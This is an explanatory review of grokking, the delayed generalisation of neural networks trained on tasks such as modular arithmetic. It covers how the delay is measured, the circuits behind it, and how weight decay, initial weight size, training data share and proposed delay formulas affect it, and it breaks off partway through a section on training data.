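# Accelerating grokking: methods that shorten delayed generalisation and what they show about training

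## What grokking is and how its delay is measured

Grokking is delayed generalisation in a neural network. The network fits its training data early, performs badly on unseen data for a long time, and then performs well on it. The word comes from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where to grok something is to understand it completely. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) used it for an effect they saw in small networks learning arithmetic tables.

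The delay before a network generalises can be very long, and researchers have proposed many ways to shorten it. These methods change the size of the weights, the form of the data, the gradients, the loss function, the optimiser or the network's internal representations. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024) claim in *Grokfast* to shorten the delay by a factor of about fifty. The significance of such a figure depends on what happens inside the network during the delay and on when one starts and stops measuring.

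### The original experiment

In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 97, they run from 0 to 96 and then start again, so 90 + 10 gives 3. All 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible additions fit in one table. Power and colleagues trained a network on part of such a table, the training set, and tested whether it could fill in the rest, the test set (which many papers call the validation set). The network received each number as a bare symbol, with nothing to show that 5 comes after 4. Random guessing would score about 1%.

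The network was a tiny transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It had two layers and about 400,000 weights (the numbers adjusted during training), excluding those that encode the symbols. For each question, it produced a raw score, or logit, for every possible answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer, so it is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Accuracy is a cruder measure because it counts only how often the correct answer has the highest logit, not by how much. The loss can therefore keep falling, and the weights keep changing, long after training accuracy has reached 100%.

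Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change as each weight changes, and then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate controls the size of this move. Adam, a widely used version, sets a separate step size for each weight using running averages of that weight's recent gradients and their squares. AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, which are common settings in this field, that fraction is one part in a thousand. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, so when each step uses the whole set, each step is one epoch.

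The best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the table for training. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. Test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell, so for most of that time the network was assigning more probability to its wrong answers. The usual practice of stopping when test performance gets worse would have ended the run long before the network generalised.

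Power and colleagues designed that run to emphasise how late generalisation can begin, using plain Adam without weight decay and a budget of a million steps. Most of their other experiments used AdamW with a weight decay of 1 and a budget of 100,000 steps. The delay was most pronounced when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise.

The network can fit the training set without learning the rule. In a side experiment, networks still reached 100% training accuracy when up to 3,000 of the training equations had been given wrong answers. Such a network has room to store every answer separately. The puzzle is why it later learns the rule, when its training accuracy has no room left to improve.

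### What happens during the wait

The accuracy curves cannot show whether the network is making progress while test accuracy is flat. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) answered this question for one network by reverse-engineering it. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the pairs for training and AdamW with a weight decay of 1. The transformer fitted the training set quickly and generalised after around 10,000 epochs.

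The finished network adds by rotating. Its embedding (the learned vector by which it represents an input symbol) places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is a frequency. In practice this means that the vector encodes cos(wa) and sin(wa). The middle layers combine the coordinates of the two inputs through the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

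and its companion for the sine, which together give the point at the angle w(a + b). The output layer then assigns each candidate answer c a logit made up of terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)). This is largest when a + b − c is zero or a multiple of 113, which is to say when c is the right answer. Wrapping round from 112 to 0 needs no special treatment, because a full turn of the circle changes nothing.

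A single circle barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the nearest wrong answer, which scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies at once (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Their waves all peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

The evidence for this reading is unusually good. A weighted sum of those five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits, and replacing the logits with that sum lowers the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing any one of the five frequencies raises the loss considerably, while removing all the other frequencies lowers it.

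Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for traces of it earlier in training. They used two main progress measures, quantities that change steadily while test accuracy stays flat. Restricted loss is the loss computed from only the five key frequencies in the logits, and it falls as the rotation algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the training loss with only those five frequencies removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorisation, which hardly depends on those frequencies, and rises as the network comes to rely on the rotations.

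The two measures, together with the size of the weights, divide the run into three phases:

- Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400. Training loss and excluded loss both fall. Restricted loss stays high, so the network is fitting the data without the key frequencies.
- Circuit formation, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400. Training loss and test loss are both flat, but excluded loss rises, restricted loss begins to fall and the weights shrink. The network is moving from stored answers to the rotation algorithm (a circuit is the part of a network that carries out a given computation).
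- Cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000. Test loss drops suddenly and the weights shrink sharply, as weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution.

The jump in test accuracy comes at the end of a process that has already run for 8,000 epochs. This counts against Beren Millidge's earlier suggestion that the network drifts at random among solutions that fit the training data until it reaches one that generalises. Because the process is gradual, a method could in principle speed up grokking by building the circuit faster or by removing the memorised answers sooner.

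Some of the abruptness comes from measuring accuracy, which reduces a continuous quantity to a count of right and wrong answers. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) analyses a simple model in which a prediction counts as correct when its squared error is below a cut-off, and accuracy rises late only because that is when the loss passes below the cut-off. *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (2026) constructs a model in which the expected loss on unseen data falls smoothly, yet the test examples turn from wrong to right within a short interval. The use of accuracy cannot fully explain the abruptness in modular addition, because the test loss also drops abruptly in the run that Nanda and colleagues dissected. Only measures based on knowledge of the algorithm change steadily in that run.

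*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that researchers typically derive those measures from the finished network and apply them to earlier checkpoints afterwards. This is their main weakness, because nobody could have computed restricted loss at epoch 5,000 without knowing which five frequencies the network would eventually use. Nanda and colleagues concede that their measures do not predict when the transition will come.

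The three phases may not carry over unchanged to other networks either. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler two-layer network without attention, trained on addition modulo 23. This network also learned waves, with each neuron settling on a single frequency. But it went through one memorisation stage and then two generalisation stages, and test loss dropped sharply in the first generalisation stage while the weights were still growing, whereas in the transformer the weights were already shrinking before test loss moved. The two experiments differ in architecture, modulus, strength of weight decay and share of data used for training (75% against 30%), so it is hard to say which difference is responsible.

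### Three ways to time it

There is no sharp line between grokking and ordinary late learning. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that researchers tend to call a case more "grokking-like" the longer the delay, the closer training accuracy comes to perfect, and the more abrupt the rise in test accuracy. Comparing methods requires a more precise criterion.

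The grokking delay is the number of training steps between a model reaching high training accuracy and reaching high test accuracy, each defined by a stated threshold. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, set both thresholds at 99%. In their reference run, training accuracy reached 99% at step 1,000 and test accuracy did so at step 33,000, a delay of 32,000 steps. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) instead uses 99% for training and 98% for validation. The definition of the delay's start seems to matter little. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), replacing a threshold on training accuracy with one on training loss moved the start by a median of 80 steps.

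The first-crossing time is the number of steps from the beginning of training until test accuracy first reaches the threshold, usually 95%. When fitting takes 1,000 steps and generalising takes 33,000, it hardly matters whether a paper reports this time or the delay. The choice matters more once a method has reduced the first-crossing time to 1,000 or 2,000 steps, because fitting then takes up a large part of it. A change that only makes the network slower to fit its training data will shorten the delay but leave the first-crossing time unchanged.

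Neither measure reflects what happens to test accuracy afterwards. The stable generalisation time does, because it is the step after which test accuracy stays above the threshold for the rest of training. In an invented run, A, the network fits its training data at step 200. Test accuracy first reaches 95% at step 1,400, falls to 30%, recovers unevenly, and stays above 95% from step 3,800 until the run ends at step 10,000. In a second invented run, B, the network also fits its training data at step 200, but test accuracy reaches 95% at step 2,000 and never drops back.

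| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| First-crossing time | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Grokking delay (to first crossing) | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| Stable generalisation time | 3,800 | 2,000 |

A is 30% quicker than B when measured by first crossing, but takes nearly twice as long to reach stable generalisation. If the experimenter had stopped each run as soon as it reached 95%, as many do to save time, they would have missed the collapse and concluded that A was faster. *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (Wang, 2026) reports both times because the ranking in a real comparison of optimisers reversed between the two measures.

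*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) uses a compromise, requiring test accuracy to exceed 98% at three evaluations in a row, because at high learning rates accuracy can swing rapidly back and forth across the threshold. This rule excludes brief spikes, but whether it would exclude run A's first period above the threshold depends on how long that period lasted and how often accuracy was evaluated.

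Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, report an experiment in which the networks that reached 95% sooner were slightly less likely to finish above it. They trained 50 two-layer transformers for a full 50,000 epochs, 25 of them ordinary and 25 with a set of changes that included holding the hidden vectors to a fixed length. All 50 crossed 95%, the ordinary networks after 18,368 epochs on average and the modified ones after 1,608, about eleven times faster. Later, 22 of the ordinary networks and 7 of the modified ones fell back below 95% at least once. At the end of training, 23 ordinary networks and 20 modified ones were above it. That difference of three networks is small, and Hampton and colleagues decided on this analysis only after seeing the results, so it is weak evidence.

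Whether test accuracy counts as stable depends on the length of the run. Prakash (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained networks, including a transformer on modular addition, far beyond the usual stopping point. Test accuracy fell back to chance while training accuracy stayed perfect. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, found that the effective rank of the embedding, roughly the number of independent directions it uses, kept falling for 10,000 steps or more after test accuracy had risen. The network may therefore be some way from its final form at the crossing time.

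### What a claimed speed-up depends on

A speed-up is a ratio, so the easiest way to get a large one is to start from a slow baseline. Ordinary settings can change the baseline considerably. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), networks with a weight decay of 1 first crossed 99% after 3,398 steps on average, while those with a weight decay of 2 took 1,528. Doubling one standard setting therefore made grokking 2.2 times faster, so a speed-up of that size over the slower baseline doesn't show that a new method adds anything. Manir and Rupa had this problem in their own work. In their first runs, the transformer grokked 2.18 times more slowly than a plain feed-forward network, but the ratio fell to 1.11 after they corrected the settings.

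Studies use different test accuracy thresholds, including 95%, 98% and 99%, and near the top a small difference can decide whether a run counts as grokking. In Manir and Rupa's reference run, test accuracy levelled off at about 99.35%. The run passed their 99% threshold at step 33,000, but with a 99.5% threshold it would have counted as a failure even after 400,000 steps.

The delay also depends on chance. Each run starts from random weights set by a number called the seed, and changing the seed alone can greatly change the delay. Manir and Rupa trained one two-layer network from five seeds with all other settings equal. Four of the delays were 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth network did not generalise within its 400,000 steps. Comparing single runs could therefore suggest a tenfold speed-up between two identical set-ups. Averaging over a few seeds only partly helps,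 because one long delay can distort the mean. Here the mean of the four successful runs is 72,000 steps, more than twice each of the three shorter delays and about a third of the longest.

Leaving out runs that never reach the threshold makes an unreliable configuration look faster than it is. Hampton and colleagues trained 25 ordinary one-layer networks, and 8 reached the threshold, after an average of 37,350 epochs. When they counted each of the 17 failures as 50,000 epochs, the full length of the run, the average rose to 45,952. That is still an underestimate, because the failures would have taken more than 50,000 epochs, and nobody knows how many more.

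The time per training step varies between methods, so a speedup measured in steps can differ from the speedup in elapsed time. Lee and colleagues measured their fiftyfold speedup in training steps until test accuracy reached 95%. Their method stores and averages the last 100 gradients, which made each step take 2.4 times as long on their hardware, so the speedup in elapsed time was 20.5-fold.

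## Weight decay and the initial size of the weights

Weight decay is the oldest way to change the delay, and most newer methods are compared with a baseline that already includes it. It pushes down the weight norm, which measures the overall size of the network's weights as the square root of the sum of their squares. Experimenters can also set the starting norm directly by multiplying all the initial weights by a constant. Adjusting these two settings can lengthen, shorten or nearly remove the delay, but researchers disagree about why.

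### Training loss and test loss at different norms

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, measured how well a network can perform at different weight norms. For each norm, they trained the network until the loss settled, rescaling the weights to that norm after every step, and recorded the training and test losses. The training loss is high at small norms, where the network cannot fit the data, and close to zero at all larger ones, so its curve is L-shaped. The test loss is lowest around one particular norm and rises on both sides, forming a U-shaped curve.

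When a network starts with a norm well above the bottom of the U, many of the solutions around it fit the training data but generalise badly. Gradient descent quickly reaches one near the starting point, and the gradient of the training loss then almost vanishes. Weight decay, now the main influence on the weights, slowly reduces the norm until the network reaches the region where test loss is low. Liu and colleagues attribute the delay to the time this takes. A network that starts near or below the bottom of the U does not need this reduction in norm.

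The first test used a toy problem in which a small network learned to imitate another network from 100 examples. With initial weights at half the standard size, the network generalised quickly regardless of weight decay. With weights at twice the standard size, it never generalised without decay, generalised late with a decay of 0.03, and sooner with a decay of 1. Decay did not change how long the network took to fit its training data.

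Larger initial weights also produced grokking on ordinary data, where it does not normally appear. Liu and colleagues cut the MNIST training set of handwritten digits from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the initial weights. The network fitted the images quickly and generalised much later. With 1,000 film reviews and initial weights six times the standard size, a network fitted the reviews within about 100 steps and began to generalise at around step 1,000, though less abruptly than in modular arithmetic. With 200 molecules and initial weights three times the standard size, the test loss dropped sharply at around step 10,000. This last run used no weight decay, so Liu and colleagues infer that training itself must have had some tendency towards solutions that generalise.

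Initial weights that are too large can therefore delay generalisation, at least when data are scarce. With the full sets of reviews or molecules, the training and test curves had similar shapes, so there was no delay. But networks grok modular arithmetic even with ordinary initial weights, which needs a separate explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest that the right norm depends on how the network represents its inputs. The later layers must learn roughly p² separate cases, one for each pair of numbers, if the embeddings are random, but only about p if they are orderly. The same initial weights can therefore suit the random embeddings and be too large for the orderly ones that the network eventually learns. MNIST depends much less on learning a new representation, because the pixels of a digit already form a usable one.

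They also ran the experiment in reverse, starting the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had analysed at 0.8 times its usual weight norm and holding the norm there throughout training. Training and test accuracy then rose together, and the delay almost disappeared. This is good evidence that the norm matters but weaker evidence of a speed-up, because a shorter delay does not necessarily mean that test accuracy first crosses the threshold earlier.

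### What decay would do by itself

The effect of decay alone is easy to calculate. At each step AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. If nothing else moves the weights, the time needed to shrink the norm from w₀ to w is

t ≈ ln(w₀/w) / (ηλ).

With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, shrinking the weights threefold takes ln 3 / 0.001, or about 1,100 steps. With a decay of 0.1, it takes about 11,000. The starting size matters less than the decay because the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the starting size, so a ninefold reduction takes only twice as long as a threefold one.

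Liu and colleagues tested the predicted relation between weight decay and the time to generalise. In the modular addition transformer, the time was inversely proportional to decay over roughly two orders of magnitude, although some seeds consistently took longer than others. On MNIST, the relation held only for decays between about 0.1 and 1. Below that range, the network generalised sooner than the formula predicts.

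The calculation leaves out two things. In the transformer, the norm first rises, peaks while the network is overfitting, and only later falls below its initial value. The gradient also does not vanish, because smaller weights produce smaller logits, which raise the training loss, and the gradient then pushes the weights back up. This resistance was strong in the run that Nanda and colleagues analysed. At its learning rate of 0.001, decay alone would have shrunk the weights by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000, during the 8,000 steps of circuit formation.

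In many simple networks, shrinking all the weights by the same factor cannot improve test accuracy. It multiplies all the logits by a common positive factor, so the answer with the highest logit stays the same. A network that has memorised its training examples therefore still relies on memorisation after its weights shrink. For test accuracy to improve, the weights must change relative to one another.

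In a second, less familiar part of their argument, Liu and colleagues describe the network by its weight norm and the disorder of its embeddings. At a large norm, the training loss is near zero whether the embeddings are orderly or not, so they do not improve while weight decay reduces the norm. Once the norm is so small that the network can barely fit the data, the gradient pushes it up while decay pushes it down. The gradient also favours more orderly embeddings, because they let the network fit the data at a smaller norm. The network then moves along the boundary between fitting and not fitting the data until its embeddings are orderly. Decay sets the speed of both stages, so the total time is still proportional to 1/(ηλ), but it is longer than the formula for pure shrinking gives. More training data changes the angle of the boundary and shortens the second stage.

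### Competition between two circuits

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) give a different account in *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency*. They suppose that the network contains two circuits that can each fit the training data, one that memorises the answers and one that generalises by computing them with a rule. The memorising circuit forms faster, but the generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning that it can produce logits of the same size with a smaller weight norm.

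The cross-entropy loss favours larger logits for the right answers, while weight decay penalises the weights that produce them. Early in training, the memorising circuit supplies nearly all of the logits because it is ready first. But the generalising circuit can produce the same logits with smaller weights. Besides shrinking the weights, weight decay therefore causes training to strengthen the generalising circuit and weaken the memorising one, without raising the training loss. This fits the circuit formation and cleanup that Nanda and colleagues observed.

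The theory also explains why the amount of data matters. Each additional training example gives the memorising circuit one more answer to store, so its cost rises. The rule costs the same however many examples there are. As a simple illustration, suppose that each stored answer adds an amount m to the squared norm and the rule costs a fixed amount g. Memorising D examples then costs mD, and the two circuits cost the same when

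D = g/m.

Varma and colleagues call this point the critical dataset size. The rule has a smaller weight-decay penalty than memorising only when the dataset is larger than this, so a network trained on less data should keep memorising however long it trains. Strengthening weight decay multiplies both penalties by the same factor, so it should speed up the change from one circuit to the other without moving the critical size.

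From this they predicted a previously unreported effect, which they named ungrokking. If a network that has already generalised continues training on a subset smaller than the critical size, memorisation becomes more efficient than generalisation again, and test accuracy should collapse. They found this in transformers trained on modular addition. Networks also forget when they continue training on different data, but usually because new examples displace the old, whereas here removing examples was enough. Test accuracy fell sharply around a particular dataset size, and its final value did not depend on the strength of weight decay, as expected from the theory. Close to the critical size they also found a late rise to only partial test accuracy, which they called semi-grokking.

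Ungrokking is strong evidence for circuit efficiency because it is hard to explain without some preference for the more efficient circuit. The theory explains the delay less completely. It assumes that the generalising circuit forms slowly but does not derive how slowly, so it predicts which circuit the network will end up using but not when it will switch. It also relies on a pressure towards small weights, yet the best-known run of Power and colleagues grokked with no weight decay. Optimisers may favour small or simple solutions by themselves, but the theory would then need a measurement of that tendency. The theory is harder to reconcile with the two-layer network of He and colleagues, whose test loss fell while its weights were still growing, and with a rival account in which weight decay mainly limits runaway growth in the logits.

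### From lazy training to feature learning

A third explanation starts from how large initial weights change the way a network learns. If a network's outputs respond strongly to its weights, it can fit the training data after changing each weight by a tiny fraction of its size. The features that its hidden layers compute from the input then stay almost as they were at random initialisation, and the network learns only how to combine them. This is lazy training, also called the kernel regime because the network behaves like a kernel method, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. In the opposite regime, feature learning, the hidden layers change to suit the task.

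In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024) argue that the delay is the time a network spends in lazy training. The network first fits the data using its initial features, which suit the task poorly, so it generalises badly. The fit is never quite perfect, however, and the small remaining gradient slowly changes the features until they support the right solution.

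They give three conditions for this to produce a visible delay. The initial features must match the task badly, since otherwise lazy training would generalise too. The training set must be large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but small enough for training loss to fall well before test loss. The network must also start out lazy. They demonstrated the effect in a two-layer network learning a quadratic function, whose laziness they adjusted by multiplying the network's output by a constant and correcting the training speed to match. A larger constant lengthened the delay, and a small one removed it. The networks were trained without weight decay and could generalise without their weight norm falling. Unlike the previous two accounts, this one attributes the delay to the scale of the outputs, which the initial weight norm usually affects but does not fully determine.

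Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) prove a related result in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*. They consider networks whose initial weights carry a large factor α and whose weight decay λ is small. Such a network first converges to the solution that a kernel method would find. It stays there until a time close to

t = ln(α)/λ,

measured in continuous time, where a step of size η counts as an amount η of time. After that it leaves for a solution with a small norm or a large margin. The formula is the earlier one for pure shrinking, since ln(α)/λ is how long decay takes to cancel the factor α. Here, though, cancelling it matters because it ends lazy training. Lyu and colleagues also built a task on which the early, kernel-like solution is the better one, and there test accuracy was high at first and later fell to about chance. So leaving lazy training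 helps only when the task needs new features.

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, point out that this proof shows only that the network approaches a point satisfying the first-order conditions for an optimum. Such a point may not be the best solution and may not generalise. They also prove that grokking can occur in a linear model with fixed features, which cannot learn features. The transition out of lazy training can therefore cause a delay, but a delay can also occur without it. Later experiments with ready-made embeddings also suggest that this transition does not fully explain grokking in modular arithmetic.

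### Three formulas for the delay

In 2026 three groups published formulas for the length of the delay, all containing a logarithm divided by the product of learning rate and weight decay. Any theory in which weight decay must shrink some quantity by a given factor produces this expression, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The theories differ in which quantity must shrink and in how closely their predictions match measured delays.

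#### Ridge regression

Xu and colleagues study ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of fixed features by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights. They use m features and n training examples, with m much larger than n. The examples determine the weights in at most n directions. In the other directions, of which there are at least m − n, changing the weights doesn't affect the training error. The gradient of the squared error is therefore zero in those directions, and it leaves the weights' random initial values unchanged. These random values make predictions on new inputs worse. Only weight decay shrinks them, multiplying them by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the weight decay.

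For normally distributed features, the last step at which the training error is still above a threshold ε comes no later than

t₁ ≤ n ln(14mν²/ε) / (2ηs),

and the test error stays above ε at least until

t₂ ≥ ln[(m − n)ν²/(8mε)] / (2.02ηλ).

Here ν² is the variance of the initial weights, and s is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the feature matrix multiplied by its own transpose, which measures how strongly the examples constrain the direction they constrain least. Weight decay appears only in the second formula, so reducing it lengthens the delay without limit. In their standard experiment, n is 100, m is 1,000, ν² and η are 1, λ is 0.0001 and ε is 0.01, and a typical value of s is about 0.47. With these numbers, the model fits its training data within about 1,500 steps, while the test error remains above the threshold for at least 12,000. Reducing the decay to 0.00001 raises that minimum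 to 120,000.

This proof covers the whole sequence of early fitting, long failure and eventual generalisation, and its assumptions are correspondingly strict. The target must be a weighted sum of the same features, the weight decay and learning rate must be small, and the final stage requires enough examples. The formulas give only bounds on the times. Xu and colleagues varied the weight decay, the number of examples and the initial variance in experiments and found that the measured times followed the predicted curves, but they give no numerical error for the fit. A two-layer nonlinear network showed the same tendencies, but its task was to output zero for every input, which weight decay would eventually achieve without any data.

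Xu and colleagues note that the model finally reaches the solution that gradient descent would have found without weight decay if the weights had started at zero. In this setting, weight decay only removes the effect of the random initial weights.

#### The norm-separation law

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, apply similar reasoning to transformers. Their law states that, up to a constant factor,

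delay = (1/γ) ln(V₁/V₂),

where V₁ is the squared weight norm when the network has fitted its training data, V₂ is the squared norm after it has generalised, and γ is the fraction by which the squared norm shrinks at each step. The derivation assumes that memorising solutions have larger norms than generalising ones, that the training gradient is zero once the network has memorised, and that the network is approximately linear near that point. The last assumption formally requires a width far above 2,000, while their transformer had a width of 128. They argue that it holds anyway because an exponential curve fits the shrinking norm almost perfectly.

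Their main test used addition modulo 97, with half of the pairs for training, a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 1 and ten seeds. The average delay was 1,000 steps, and the law predicted 1,251. Across 60 runs, a version of the law that uses only information available when the network first fits its training data predicted the delay with an average error of 34.6%. These predictions are imprecise but useful for deciding how long to keep training.

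The published numbers do not quite support the law as stated. The paper reports a measured shrinkage rate γ of 0.0014 per step, compares it with the 0.001 expected from decay, and concludes that AdamW amplifies the decay by about 40%. But multiplying every weight by 0.999 multiplies the squared norm by 0.998, so decay alone gives a rate of 0.002. The measured shrinkage was slower than that, as one would expect if the gradient counteracts it. In the experiment on different moduli, the reported norms reproduce the paper's predictions only with the rate of 0.002. For a modulus of 97, this rate gives the published prediction of 1,322 steps, while the fitted rate would give about 1,800, nearly twice the measured 950.

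However, the experiments by Truong and colleagues are informative as a test of decay alone. The table compares four strengths of decay, with ten runs each. The delays in the third column are derived from the rescaled delays they report, and the last column applies the formula for pure shrinking to their measured norms.

| Weight decay | Mean steps to 99% test accuracy | Approximate delay | Decay alone |
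|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12,700 | 12,100 | 9,700 |
| 0.3 | 4,900 | 4,200 | 3,950 |
| 0.5 | 3,150 | 2,150 | 2,400 |
| 1 | 2,100 | 990 | 1,140 |

The simple formula predicts each of these delays to within about 20%. It did far worse for the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, possibly because of the amount of training data. Truong and colleagues trained on 50% of the pairs and Nanda and colleagues on 30%, which is close to the minimum of about 25% that Liu and colleagues found for that network. Liu and colleagues' account is that near the minimum, the network spends much longer moving along the boundary where the gradient opposes decay.

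Increasing weight decay tenfold cut the delay between fitting the training data and generalising by a factor of about twelve. The total time to generalise fell only by a factor of six, because the network took longer to fit its training data under stronger decay, roughly 1,100 steps instead of 600.

Outside this one comparison the law does less well. Across seven moduli its predictions correlate strongly with the measured delays (0.91), but they vary too little. From modulus 53 to modulus 127 the measured delay fell from 2,086 steps to 585, while the predicted delay fell only from 1,679 to 1,004. For multiplication modulo 97 the delay was about three and a half times as long as for addition. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the larger ratio of norms, but the logarithm of that ratio is only about a fifth larger. The law also predicts that a twentyfold reduction in the learning rate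 will make the delay about twenty times longer if the norms stay the same, but in their experiment the time to generalise rose from 840 steps to about 100,000, a factor of 120.

#### The stochastic-geometric law

Luo, Gagné and colleagues (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, add the randomness of training to the picture. Networks usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so each step contains some noise. Luo and colleagues picture the possible weights as nested regions. Initial weights lie on a thin outer shell, memorising solutions on a shell inside it, and generalising solutions in a core at the centre. They then calculate how long a randomly disturbed path takes, on average, to travel from the memorising shell to the core:

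τ ≈ (s/(ηλ)) ln(ρ₁/ρ₂) + c₁/(bλ) + c₂/λ².

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the weight norms at the two boundaries without noise, b is the batch size, and s reflects the typical gradient size, by which Adam divides its steps. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the task. The first term is the familiar one, and the others correct it for the path the weights take. When weight decay is very weak, the last term grows fastest, so the delay can rise more steeply than 1/λ.

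The derivation assumes a small learning rate, a large batch, and gradient noise that becomes small and equal in all directions late in training. It also assumes Adam with a weight penalty inside the loss, unlike AdamW. Adam rescales that penalty along with the rest of the gradient, so values of λ are not comparable between the two methods. Luo and colleagues used 0.0001 by default, while AdamW experiments often use 1.

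They tested the law on addition modulo 127 and on combining two rearrangements of five objects, with ten runs for each setting. As they varied the learning rate, the batch size and the penalty, the measured times followed curves of the predicted shape. But they fitted the curves to the data, so the test covers only the shape of the relation, not the length of any particular delay, and they give no overall prediction error. There is also reason to doubt the approximation at their standard settings, where η is 0.001 and λ is 0.0001. The ratio η/λ is then 10, so apart from the constants, each further correction in powers of η/λ is 10 times as large as the one before, and the formula is reliable only if the constants happen to be small.

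### When stronger decay stops helping

All of these formulas imply that more decay shortens the delay, which is true within limits. In experiments by Truong and colleagues, the upper limit was just above the most common setting. With a decay of 1, all ten runs generalised, after an average of 2,100 steps. With a decay of 2, only three did, after an average of about 44,000 steps, and with a decay of 5 none did. At the low end, no run with a decay of 0.01 or less generalised within 15,000 steps.

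Strong decay fails because a network needs weights of a certain size to fit the training data. In Liu and colleagues' L-shaped curve, training loss rises below this size. The norm settles where the effects of the gradient and decay balance, and if decay is too strong, it settles below the norm that the task requires. At a decay of 2, the squared norm in Truong and colleagues' networks was only about 600 when the networks fitted the data, compared with 2,650 at a decay of 1. Liu and colleagues also found that very strong decay interfered with training on MNIST.

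The limit depends on the optimiser. Truong and colleagues repeated their standard experiment with plain gradient descent in place of AdamW, keeping the learning rate of 0.001 and the decay of 1. None of the five networks fitted its training data, and their weights shrank almost to zero. AdamW adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its steps can offset the decay even when the gradients are small. Plain gradient descent takes steps in proportion to the gradient, and here those steps were too small to offset the decay.

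The effect of weight decay also depends on the rest of the set-up. Raising the decay from 1 to 2 stopped most of Truong and colleagues' networks from generalising at all, but sped up the networks in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*. A fair baseline therefore requires a search for the best decay in each new set-up. Making the initial weights smaller avoids the conflict between fitting the data and shrinking the weights, because the network has less excess norm to lose, but Liu and colleagues warn that starting with weights that are too small also makes training harder.

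## Training data, input encodings and transferred embeddings

Liu and colleagues suggest in *Omnigrok* that the delay in modular arithmetic comes from having to learn a representation of the numbers. If so, the delay should depend on how many equations the network trains on and how each number is encoded. Experimenters have varied both, and some have given the network a representation that another network had already learned.

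### The share of the table used for training

Power and colleagues measured how the amount of training data affects the time a network takes to generalise. They used a table of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects, in which each of the 14,400 entries gives the result of applying one rearrangement after another. They trained networks on different shares of the table, with seven seeds per share and up to 500,000 steps, and recorded the median step at which test accuracy first reached 99%. When the share was between about 25% and 30%, removing one percentage point of the table (144 entries) from the training data raised that median by 40 to 50%, which compounds to a factor of 5.4 to 7.6 over five points.

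The time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to fall as the set shrank, so nearly all the extra time came after the networks had fit the training set. Within this range of training shares, networks trained on less data took longer to generalise but still reached 100% test accuracy. With larger shares, the training and test curves rose almost together. Adding data is therefore the simplest way to shorten the delay, but it is of limited use as a method because each equation added to the training set leaves one fewer unseen equation for the network to predict.

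The amount of data needed also depends on the operation. Symmetric operations such as x + y tended to need less than closely related asymmetric ones such as x − y. For x³ + xy² + y, networks did not generalise within the training budget even when trained on up to 95% of the data.

Varma and colleagues explained the data threshold by the rising cost of memorisation. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, explain it by how tightly the training equations constrain the embeddings. Their toy network adds the embeddings of the two inputs and passes the sum to a decoder, a small network that produces the answer. Suppose that 6 + 8 is in the training set and 5 + 9 is not. If the embeddings satisfy

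E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈,

the decoder receives the same input in both cases and answers 14 in both. The four embeddings then form a parallelogram, which extends a memorised answer to an unseen question.

Training creates these parallelograms. When two training examples have the same answer, a decoder that fits both, and never gives the same output for different inputs, must receive the same sum for both. Each such pair of examples is therefore a linear equation that the embeddings have to satisfy, and the equations combine to imply others. For the numbers 0 to 5, as few as seven of the 21 possible sums can force the embeddings onto a line with equal spacing. (The paper counts eight, but its list includes 2 + 4 twice.)

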